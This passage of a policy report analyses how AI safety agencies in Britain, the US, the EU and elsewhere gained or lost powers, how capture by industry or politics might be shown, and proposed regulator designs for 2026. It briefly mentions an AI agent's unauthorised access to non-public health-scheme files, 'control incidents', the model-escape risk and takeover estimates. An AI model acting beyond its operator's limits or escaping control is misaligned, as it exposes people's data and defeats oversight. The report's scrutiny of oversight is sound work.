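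These powers let the office decide political as well as technical matters, because the Act leaves the Commission to judge when a danger is serious enough to take a model off the market. Legislators delegated this choice openly in a statute, whereas agencies in Britain and America could take on political decisions gradually.

The amendments of July 2026 expanded the office's remit again. The Commission had proposed that the office supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms. National authorities would otherwise have done much of this work.

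### Newer and smaller agencies

Other governments have mostly set up similar technical institutes, but on a smaller scale. Japan opened one in February 2024 inside an existing public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Canada followed in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and divided the research between an independent institute and a government laboratory. South Korea opened its institute the same month, within a state research centre for electronics. Korea then wrote its institute into law, which neither Britain nor the United States had managed to do. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, names an AI safety research institute and lists its tasks, including risk analysis, evaluation methods and cooperation abroad. These tasks resemble what the institute was already doing, so the Act strengthened its legal basis more than it widened its remit. If Lewis's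 findings apply to Korea, that should make the institute harder to abolish.

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, after Leung had travelled there to explain the British model. Under an agreement of May 2026, the two institutes will exchange information and possibly staff. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also gives the current name of the institutes' international network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network and its two founding agencies have dropped "safety" from their names, while Australia, Canada, Japan and Korea have kept it, although the agencies study many of the same dangers. An agency's name seems to be a better guide to the words its government is comfortable with than to the work its testers do.

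Spain approved the statute of a supervisory agency for AI, AESIA, by royal decree in August 2023, almost a year before the AI Act became law. The decree gave the agency the job of supervising compliance with the forthcoming European rules, along with providing advice and training. Such an agency can gain work without a new national decision, because amendments to the European rules change what it has to enforce.

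### What came before each change

The table lists the six clearest changes to the subjects or powers of the British, American and EU bodies. It leaves out each agency's founding, as well as budgets and changes of department, since these did not by themselves add a subject or a power.

| Date | Change | Who decided, and how | Kind of matter | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AISI gets a criminal misuse team and disclaims bias and free speech | Technology secretary, in a speech | Adds technical work, drops a partly political subject | Change of government in July 2024; DeepSeek's success in January 2025 |
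| June 2025 | CAISI gets duties on foreign AI and against foreign regulation | Commerce secretary, in a statement | Both | Change of government in January 2025; DeepSeek |
| July 2025 | CAISI is to check Chinese models for party positions | White House, in a policy plan | Mostly political, with a technical method | The same |
| July 2026 | AI Office supervises more systems | EU legislators, in a statute | Both | The Commission's own proposal |
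| August 2026 | AI Office can investigate, restrict and fine | EU legislators, in a statute of 2024 | Both | ChatGPT's release in November 2022 |
| October 2026 | AISI is to help plan the response to agent incidents | AI minister, in a speech | Mostly technical | Incidents from July to September; new Prime Minister in July |

Two of the six changes mainly followed new capabilities or incidents. The clearer case is the British task of October 2026, which the minister justified by pointing to that year's hacks. The AI Office's enforcement powers also count, because lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to the draft Act after ChatGPT had shown what such models could do. Those powers took effect three years and eight months after ChatGPT appeared, whereas the British task came three months after the attack on Hugging Face, since a minister can act faster when the response needs no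 legal force.

Three of the six remit changes mainly followed a change of government, two of them after the same American election. Only the July 2026 amendments look like something an agency requested, and even that request came from the Commission as a whole. No public announcement shows AISI or CAISI asking to take on a new subject.

Timing alone is weak evidence for the effect of new capabilities, because alarming events in AI are so frequent. If they occur at random about once every three months, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one falls in the three months before any given date, so about four in six arbitrary decisions would appear to follow one. Changes of government are rarer. Between November 2023 and November 2026, Britain and the United States each had one election that put a different party in office, and each renamed its institute less than eight months after the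 new government arrived. If the renamings had happened at random times in those 36 months, the chance of both falling within eight months of a new government's arrival would be about 5 per cent. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence that changes of government led to the renamings, because the length of the window comes from the cases themselves and the two governments watch each other. Kyle announced the British change days after a summit in Paris at which the American Vice-President had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

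The content of the changes is more informative than their dates. After DeepSeek's success, the British and American governments both told their institutes to test foreign models, and governments led by other parties would probably have done the same. A new Chinese model doesn't explain why Britain said its institute would not focus on bias, or why the United States told its testers to oppose foreign regulation. Those choices match what each new government was saying about AI in general. New capabilities and incidents therefore seem to explain most of the technical subjects the agencies gained, while changes of government seem to explain much of what happened to the political subjects. The main exception is the early loss of the American working group on society.

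Six cases can't establish this. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, including AISI, and warns that so few "support pattern identification, not causal inference". The six cases here are also not fully independent, since they concern only three agencies and two of them came from the same administration, seven weeks apart. Reclassifying a single case would change the ranking of the explanations.

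The count is probably least reliable for changes the agencies themselves requested. Elections have known dates and incidents are usually documented, but an official can informally suggest a new subject to a minister, which may leave no record. AISI's senior technologist advised the Prime Minister while the institute's work was growing, and the minister's speech doesn't show whether the idea came from the technologist.

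## Interviews, agreements and lobbying records on the capture of AI agencies

Companies and politicians can influence an AI safety agency in conversations that leave little trace, so the direct evidence of capture comes mainly from interviews, government disclosures about access to models, and officials who talk to reporters. Most of this evidence shows that someone had the means or a motive to steer an agency. Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires evidence that the agency departed from the public interest because of that influence.

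### What policy experts told researchers

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews about industry influence on American AI policy, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, and people at universities, research organisations, think tanks and a foundation. Three interviews were with people in EU organisations and one was with a British expert. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Interviewees first discussed what AI regulation should achieve, then chose from a table the ways of influencing policy that they considered most important for companies.

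Two of the researchers independently coded the transcripts, marking where an interviewee mentioned a particular goal, type of company or channel of influence. The other two settled disagreements. The researchers describe the agreement between coders as very high but give no figure.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
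| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Industry money and computing power steer university research | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to executives' technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence the coverage that officials read | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
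| Information overload | Companies send more material than officials can assess | 1 |

Only one expert therefore raised the problem of too much information, which Wendy Wagner has described, and that expert mentioned the many industry comments on a NIST risk framework.

Most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI reflected capture, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. None suggested that companies were trying to shape the design of governing institutions, but the US institute was only about three months old at the time. Most feared that regulation would be too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors, as Stigler's theory would predict, and one of them thought regulatory barriers irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier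 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers. It predicts that a central AI regulator would face more pressure from groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as teachers, lawyers and the media.

These counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, and a channel can be important without changing a decision. The interviewees chose from a list the researchers gave them, and some were recruited through personal referrals, so they may share the same impressions. Even if all 17 had said that policy was captured, a reader would still need to know which decision had changed and what it would have been otherwise. The experts did not agree on what the public interest is. They named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm had wide support.

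The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. The British expert worried that this turns a political question into a specialist one and excludes other groups with a stake in it. A purely technical remit makes an agency's findings easier to check, but it may also help companies if legislators come to treat the technical questions as the only ones.

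### Lobbying figures and news reports

The lobbying figures that Wei and colleagues cite are from 2023. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent that year, and industry hired 85 per cent of them. In Brussels, 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered were with industry.

This is good evidence of effort, which is the easiest part of the standard to meet. But the figures cover lobbying of legislators and the Commission, and they predate nearly everything AISI and CAISI have done. American lobbyists must name the federal agencies they contact, so a researcher could at least count the filings that mention NIST. British records are thinner because only hired consultants have to register as lobbyists, not a developer's own staff.

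Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news articles about large international AI events for signs of corporate influence. They found 27 established patterns of "corporate capture", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, and compared the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The study is more recent and systematic than the interviews, but reporters write about conflicts and announcements, and rarely about a test that an agency quietly dropped. Even when they describe a company pressing its case at a summit, they can seldom show what a government would have done without that pressure.

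### What voluntary access allows

An access agreement could be better evidence than an interview, because it would set out what a company can stop an agency from seeing or publishing, but the public knows only the outlines of these agreements. When the US institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, it said that it would get major new models before and after their release, do joint research with the companies and give them feedback. It did not say in the announcement whether a company could delay or veto a report. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft in May 2026, without explanation.

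Developers' published safety documents give some idea of what findings they will accept. Transformer reports that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. However, developers choose the wording and can often fix a flaw before disclosing it.

In September 2026 AISI did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, a major American model, according to a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic said the model was available only to some American organisations. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

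The missing model is therefore on the record, but the reason for its absence comes from unnamed sources. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes this to "a person familiar with the matter" and a senior administration official. An unnamed British official then confirmed it, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The senior administration official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Astra unless American officials had reviewed Astra first.

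Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, presents the episode more as a choice by the companies, and says it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Anthropic may have used its own veto as a developer, or it may have followed a White House request, in which case a foreign government used the veto. Neither would amount to capture, because nothing suggests that AISI changed a finding or a decision. The evidence of capture would be much stronger if AISI had toned down a report to get access to the next model.

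Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing the newest models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not among the companies the White House had reportedly approached. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that AISI again had access to major American models before release, but this doesn't establish that it ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan was cautious about how long the access would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed," he said, according to The Indian Express.

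The episode complicates the case for a legal right of access. Such a right would stop a developer from using access as a favour, but a British law could not override an American ban. Earlier in 2026 the US Commerce Department had put export controls on Mythos and Fable, and a company could not obey both a ban of that kind and a British demand for access.

### Testers who came from the laboratories

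AI safety agencies recruit from the companies they test because few other places train people to do the work. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a general problem in which policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek help from dominant companies with an interest in the answer. Hiring experts away from those companies is one way to avoid this, though it has its own risks. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with what people intend. Collin Burns, who briefly ran CAISI in April 2026, had been a researcher at Anthropic. AISI has also recruited from the intelligence services. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

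These people moved in the opposite direction from the patent examiners Tabakovic and Wollmann studied. A recruit from a developer may keep friends, shares or opinions from the old job, but she has no need to impress her former employer unless she hopes to go back. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought many would want to, and compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts had ties to the industry or would look for work there after government. Other interviewees thought the revolving door was not yet a serious problem. Most of the interviewees' examples were politicians' staff, such as an aide to the Senate majority leader who joined Microsoft, and none was a model tester.

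### Political steering of the American center

The American record for 2026 shows much more interference than the British one. The two fullest accounts are Transformer's article and the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and both rely partly on unnamed sources. Transformer argues openly for a stronger center, and its main funder is the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving.

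| When (2026) | What happened | What the account rests on |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removed Burns four days after he started | Transformer; the Associated Press also reports that he lost the job within days |
| April | The commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI | An unnamed Commerce official, in a report by The Information that Reuters relays |
| June | The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models | Transformer; the Associated Press confirms that publication stopped and that Congress asked why |
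| October | The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House | An unnamed White House official, in the same report by The Information |
| Autumn | CAISI staff received a request to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials, in the Associated Press story |

Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A president may choose who runs a small government office, and a recent job at one of the companies being tested is a legitimate concern. But Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and in November the center still had no permanent head, which made it less able to resist instructions.

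The halt to published assessments comes closest to political capture. The public has an interest in knowing whether a model's safeguards work, and a secret test result is of little use to them. The government may have had a good reason, since a detailed account of a model's hacking ability could help an attacker, but in that case it could have published shorter versions. Political capture requires an end outside the center's mandate, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the center, so its motive remains unknown.

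CAISI still published some guidance. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents that the center and two security agencies published on 16 October. They include a definition of a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Such guidance does not assess any company's model. The work that stopped could have embarrassed a particular developer, or an official who had approved its product. That pattern is consistent with a wish to protect companies or the White House, but also with a concern about security, because the assessments contained the sensitive details.

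By August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, so if the aim was to please the industry, at least one large company seems to have wanted something else. The removal of a former Anthropic researcher also suggests hostility to one developer more than deference to all of them.

The center's tests appear to have had little effect on the year's biggest decisions about American models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and that Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. But the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable came out of a struggle between advisers with access to the President. Politico named seven officials who took part in the first discussions, none of them from CAISI. The treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to work with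 Anthropic on reopening access. CAISI also played only a small part in the decision to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

This is weak evidence of capture. Someone has to weigh a model's danger against its value, and elected governments can reasonably keep that decision for themselves. The evidence would be stronger if the advisers had changed CAISI's results to suit a choice they had already made, but no account claims that they did. Companies also have less reason to influence CAISI's findings when those findings affect decisions so little and they can go to the President's advisers directly.

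On 4 October 2026 President Trump added another body above the center, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads its four leaders. The other three run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology work and the government's personnel office. In a post reproduced in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), Trump told the task force to keep America ahead in AI and to protect the interests of Americans. These two aims resemble the double mandate that caused trouble in aviation and offshore oil. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was also advising the President on AI, according to AFP. Nvidia sells the chips that most frontier models run on.

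According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do about them. It will also review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. The report could give CAISI's tests more influence by relying on them. But the task force has also taken on the job of advising the President on AI policy, which a technical institute might otherwise have acquired, so it may limit CAISI's remit whether or not anyone intends it to.

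### Whether company support is itself capture

Some critics think the industry captured the American institute from the beginning. In October 2024 several technology companies asked Congress to make the institute permanent. Paul Winfree, a former Trump official, called this "classic regulatory capture" in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* and accused the companies of choosing their own regulator. He also objected to the institute's staff, citing Christiano's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover that leaves most humans dead.

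Winfree's argument meets one part of the standard because the companies did act, but Winfree does not identify a test or recommendation that the institute changed for them. Two years later, Congress had still not granted the companies' request to make the institute permanent. Christiano's views also fit poorly with a charge of favouring the industry, unless the point is that fear of AI will produce rules that keep out smaller competitors.

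Accusations of capture can serve companies. The forum post *reverse regulatory capture* uses that phrase for industry interests that complain of capture in order to oppose regulation, and Wei and colleagues also doubt that some corporate accusations are sincere. It therefore matters who makes the accusation, but this does not answer Winfree. Companies might support a permanent institute because a respected tester reassures their customers, or because a weak one helps them avoid a regulator. Their specific requests would help distinguish these motives. A company that wants more money for the institute but opposes compulsory access and a right to publish probably prefers a weak institute.

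Publishing critical findings doesn't prove that an agency is independent, because a partly captured one would publish many of the same findings and hide only the worst. AISI's reports of vulnerabilities in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore only some evidence of its independence. Suppose an independent institute would publish something critical about 90 per cent of the models it tests, and a partly captured one about 80 per cent. Five critical reports in a row would then raise the probability of independence from 50 per cent to only about 64 per cent. A report that a developer had tried to stop would be stronger evidence than all five together.

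### Records that would settle the question

Several kinds of document could distinguish these explanations, and most of them probably exist already:

- The full access agreements would show whether a developer can delay, edit or veto a report.
- Drafts of CAISI's unpublished assessments, with any comments from developers and the White House, would show whether a serious finding disappeared and after whose objection.
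- The June instruction to stop publishing would show who gave it and why.
- A log of the models AISI asked for, with the dates and reasons for each refusal, would show whether developers became less cooperative after critical reports.
- Testers' shareholdings, job negotiations and later employers would allow a small version of the patent study.
- Companies' private proposals for a permanent institute would show which powers they wanted it to have.

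Reporting on the Commerce Department's control of chip exports suggests how useful dated records can be. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times account in which Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the sequence of events alone cannot prove otherwise. But it gives investigators a specific decision to ask about, which nobody yet has for CAISI's tests.

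Some of the American documents may come out in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate the White House's ties to the industry, and that Democrats and outside groups also want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Congress can subpoena CAISI's drafts and the White House's messages about them, though the administration may resist. Congress has no such power over AISI, so outsiders will have to rely on what the institute tells parliamentary committees and on freedom of information requests, which the government can refuse on security grounds.

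## Agency designs in the draft laws and proposals of 2026

Neither AISI nor CAISI can stop a company from training or releasing a model. In the autumn of 2026 two British parliamentary committees, the Australian government, an American legal scholar and the head of Anthropic each proposed giving some public body more power over developers. The proposals differ on who should test models, who should decide that a danger is too great, and how easily the agency could take on a new subject. Most are recommendations rather than bills, so the drafters of any law will still have to settle many of the clauses that affect capture, such as those on appointments and funding.

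### A technical institute beside a separate regulator

In its 18 November report, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed keeping AISI as a centre for testing and research and creating a new regulator alongside it. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit a release, or suspend a service with uncontrollable risks. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

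Under this design, the people who test a model do not have the power to block it. Laffont and Tirole's theory supports this separation, because a developer gains less from silencing an institute whose reports lead to no fine or ban. But the regulator would act partly on AISI's evidence, so a bad result could stop a product launch even though AISI had no new power. The developer would then again have a strong motive to influence the testers. The committee also wants developers to give independent evaluators meaningful access. That would help, because a developer gains less from AISI's silence when somebody else may find the same flaw.

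The regulator would also need its own technical staff. The FAA left most of the work on the 737 MAX's software to Boeing and then could not properly judge it. A regulator made up mainly of lawyers would depend on AISI in much the same way, although AISI, unlike Boeing, doesn't sell the product.

Under the plan, ministers decide which risks society should accept. Developers of "designated high-risk systems" would have to prove their safety claims and admit evaluators, so whoever designates the systems controls how far the regulator's remit extends. If the regulator keeps the list, it can expand its own remit. Ministers could also add a subject by order if they kept the list, but the addition would at least be public.

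Under the plan, AISI would supply the technical evidence for ministers' decisions, which comes close to a duty on ministers to consult it. It would become one only if the bill obliged them to ask AISI before setting a limit. The committee argues that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right there is to challenge them. A duty to publish AISI's advice would follow naturally from that, and would make it easier to notice when testers had recommended a threshold mainly because they had the resources to measure it.

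Australia's government proposed a similar arrangement in the same month. iTnews traces the proposal to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files linked to an old data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A "new targeted regulator for AI safety" would enforce duties on every frontier AI company operating in Australia, with significant penalties. Companies would have to manage serious risks, keep their systems secure, allow independent evaluation and quickly disclose rogue behaviour by their models. The existing Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

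The ministers expect that work to develop "as global standards evolve". If the Australian statute ties companies' duties directly to those standards, the duties could grow whenever an international body revises the standards, without a vote in Parliament. If the statute lists the duties itself and lets the regulator use the standards as guidance, Parliament will keep more control but will have to amend the law more often.

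Both governments would need legislation to create such a regulator. That should make the separation harder to undo than the breakup of the American offshore oil regulator, which a cabinet secretary carried out by order.

### One regulator for all of AI

In a report published on 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a single independent body to cover every sector, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The body would test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, issue mandatory codes of practice, punish companies that broke them and order the withdrawal of unacceptably risky systems. It could also order remedies for individuals, who could get them without prohibitive costs.

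A body with these powers would deal with political matters from its first day. Deciding whether an employer may use software to judge job applicants, for example, means weighing the applicants' interests against the employer's. Capture would therefore be harder to prove, but it might also be harder for any one industry to achieve, because employers, hospitals, banks and campaign groups would all be watching.

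The Joint Committee on Human Rights justifies such a wide remit by arguing that existing law leaves gaps. In its press release *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee explains that the law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. A hospital may have to answer for a biased diagnostic tool that it did not build and cannot inspect. Computer Weekly reports that neither Ofcom, the communications regulator, nor the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can refuse a new AI product or approve it in advance. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared AI to medicines and said that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator.

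Regulators who gave evidence preferred a coordinating body to a single "super-regulator", partly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Mondaq reports that the ICO told the committee AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The regulators may be right, but they have an interest in the outcome because a new regulator could take work from them. Legislators had the same reason to be wary when the EU's data protection authorities asked to supervise AI.

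Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), three lawyers at the firm Brabners, argue in *AI & Human Rights* that a single regulator might lack the specialist knowledge to understand how hospitals and law firms use AI, and might treat the two too much alike.

A narrow remit also makes it easier to hold an agency to account. Suppose a single regulator has 60 staff working on frontier models, and a scandal about recruitment software leads it to reassign 40 of them. Frontier testing would shrink by two thirds without any minister or legislator deciding that it mattered less. With a separate frontier agency, somebody would have to cut its budget in public. Ting's theory supports separating tasks for a similar reason, at least when an agency cares more about one task than legislators do.

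The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, suggests a compromise in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. If Parliament starts with a narrow bill, it should focus on building regulatory capacity and understanding the risks to public safety from frontier AI. Existing regulators would need much more money, expertise and power, and perhaps some shared staff. Publishing a plan for the rest of the legislation at the same time would reduce the temptation to give every neglected problem to the first new agency.

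The human rights committee proposes a "single" regulator, but it also wants to put AISI on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to AISI for testing. Since the regulator would also run tests, two public bodies might examine the same model. This would make capture harder, because a developer would have to influence both. But if the statute didn't divide their work clearly, each would have a reason to claim the other's, as Maor's theory of jurisdictional claims predicts.

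Britain's government has adopted neither committee's design. It was due to answer the human rights committee by 14 November, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed "with no commitments". In April Narayan told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, with AISI building the evidence for government decisions. On 30 November Burnham proposed four international safeguards: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. This gives ministers a place to settle political questions about AI that might otherwise have been left to AISI.

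### Writing the American institute into law

Three American proposals would give a technical institute a permanent basis in law: H.R. 9363, a House bill; the draft Great American AI Act; and the Future of AI Innovation Act, which senators first introduced in 2024. The 2024 version of the Future of AI Innovation Act would have had the institute develop voluntary standards and work with the national laboratories to test AI systems, but developers would still have decided whether to give it their models.

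Lewis's survival figures support putting the institute in a statute, because agencies that Congress created faced about half the yearly risk of ending that other agencies did. The figures are weaker evidence on whether a statute prevents interference with an agency that survives. A founding law would not by itself have stopped the White House from removing CAISI's director after four days, or the administration from halting publication of the center's assessments. To make such a halt unlawful, the statute could require the institute to publish a summary of every completed assessment within, say, 60 days, leaving out dangerous details, and to send the full assessment to the relevant committees of Congress.

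A statute can also preserve the wrong tasks. Since June 2025, CAISI has had the political duty of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. A bill that copied CAISI's current duties would give this one a stronger legal basis too.

If the list of tasks is exhaustive, the commerce secretary can't add a subject without going back to Congress. If it ends with a phrase such as "other duties that the Secretary assigns", the secretary can change the remit as easily as in 2025. An open list lets the agency respond faster to new dangers, which matters when models improve every few months, but it doesn't protect the agency from political assignments. A compromise would let the secretary add only testing and research tasks.

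Even if a law authorises a budget, Congress must separately appropriate the money, normally every year. An institute with a permanent mandate and $10 million a year could still be too small to test more than a few models, and would then depend on developers for most of its information.

### An independent commission after the removal ruling

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes an American regulator with five members, including a chair. Cass Sunstein is a legal scholar who, under President Obama, ran the White House office that reviews regulations. His commission could investigate companies, require regular reports, make binding rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. He leaves open whether it should also license developers, and calls all his suggestions preliminary.

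He thinks there is a good argument for making the commission independent of the President, to reduce political pressure. American independent agencies have traditionally relied on a rule that the President may dismiss their members only "for cause", such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of protection in 1935. In 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, over policy rather than misconduct, and the Court could reconsider the protection in her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*.

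Sunstein writes that the Court has since thrown the idea of independent agencies onto "the constitutional garbage heap", except for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others. He thinks Congress probably could not make an AI commission independent now, though he does not rule it out. The President might instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. No court could enforce that promise, but Sunstein thinks it could still be important.

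The record since 2025 gives little reason to rely on such restraint. Hanson lost his seat on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without being given a cause. Unlike an agency with one head, a commission can also be left with too few members to act. If the law required three of the five members for any decision, a President could stop the commission from acting by dismissing three and not replacing them. In January 2025, President Trump removed a member of the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and workers, and the board lacked enough members to decide cases for most of that year. A statute could reduce this danger by letting the remaining members, or senior staff, keep existing safety orders in force.

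The ruling may matter less than it appears, since Maggetti found that independence in practice depended partly on things other than the law, such as links with similar agencies abroad. Sunstein would authorise the commission to coordinate with its foreign counterparts, but in consultation with officials such as the Secretary of State and the White House budget director. The President's appointees would therefore have a say in the foreign links that might make the commission less dependent on him.

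Consultation in this proposal runs mostly the opposite way from the European duty. Sunstein suggests that the commission should in some cases have to consult the Secretaries of Defense and State and the budget director, but he does not propose requiring Congress to consult the commission on draft laws. The commission would, however, have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in classified and unclassified versions. An unclassified version of CAISI's assessments would have answered the best argument for its silence in 2026, which was that the assessments contained details useful to attackers.

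Sunstein tentatively suggests that AI companies might pay for the commission. The FDA's experience suggests that renegotiating the fee with the industry every five years is a greater danger than the fee itself. A levy set at a fixed share of revenue would avoid that negotiation, but with about five frontier developers, one company's bad year could still cause a budget shortfall.

The other clause would require the commission to consider costs and benefits when it makes rules. Critics of nuclear regulation complained that the regulator's old mandate left out the harm caused by delay, and this clause would prevent the same omission. It would also make the commission decide whose gains outweigh whose losses, which is a political task, though the statute would at least delegate that task openly.

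Sunstein would allow the commission to take emergency action against "imminent or catastrophic threats". Because of the "or", a fairly small harm would qualify if it were about to happen, and a distant one would qualify if it were catastrophic. If the wording were "and", the commission could act only against an imminent catastrophe.

### Industry bodies and licensed auditors

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an oversight body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and pay its fees. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The SEC, a public agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. FINRA's board has more public representatives than industry representatives.

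Such a body could probably pay enough to hire from AI companies, and its staff would know the technology well. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm matters much to its income. An AI equivalent might have five, each paying roughly a fifth of the costs. The members would also judge their direct rivals. They might go easy on one another in the hope of the same treatment, or use a safety objection to delay a competitor's launch.

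The comparison also shows that private oversight would still require a capable public agency. That agency would have to do the SEC's job, and it would need to be able to test frontier models to judge whether a proposed safety rule was adequate. The regulatory-markets model has the same problem, because the government has to find what private regulators missed.

Licensed auditors are a more limited form of private oversight, since they check companies but do not write the rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* compares his idea to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks. Evaluators inside a company can notice things it would never report, but they are also exposed every day to its way of seeing things, the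 kind of influence that Kwak called cultural capture. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would limit this influence but lose some of their knowledge.

Who hires the auditors matters even more. Bova and colleagues expected companies to pay more to private regulators they hoped would evaluate them favourably. If a developer chooses its own auditor, a strict auditor risks losing the contract. An agency that assigned auditors and paid them from a common fund would remove most of that pressure.

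### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's outline

Anthropic has also shared a private draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes duties to test for serious risks, publish safety plans, report major incidents and protect whistleblowers. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and its models. They would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

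The government could block a model only under narrow conditions:

- The danger is foreseeable and close, and the model could cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt.
- That risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
- The Department of Commerce asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

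All other federal agencies would lose the ability to suspend it. A flaw that threatened $900 million in damage or was likely to injure 40 people would not qualify. The thresholds leave the agency little room to expand into political matters, because Congress would already have decided how much harm is too much. But somebody must still judge whether a 1 per cent chance of a model causing $50 billion in damage, for example, is a "foreseeable" risk.

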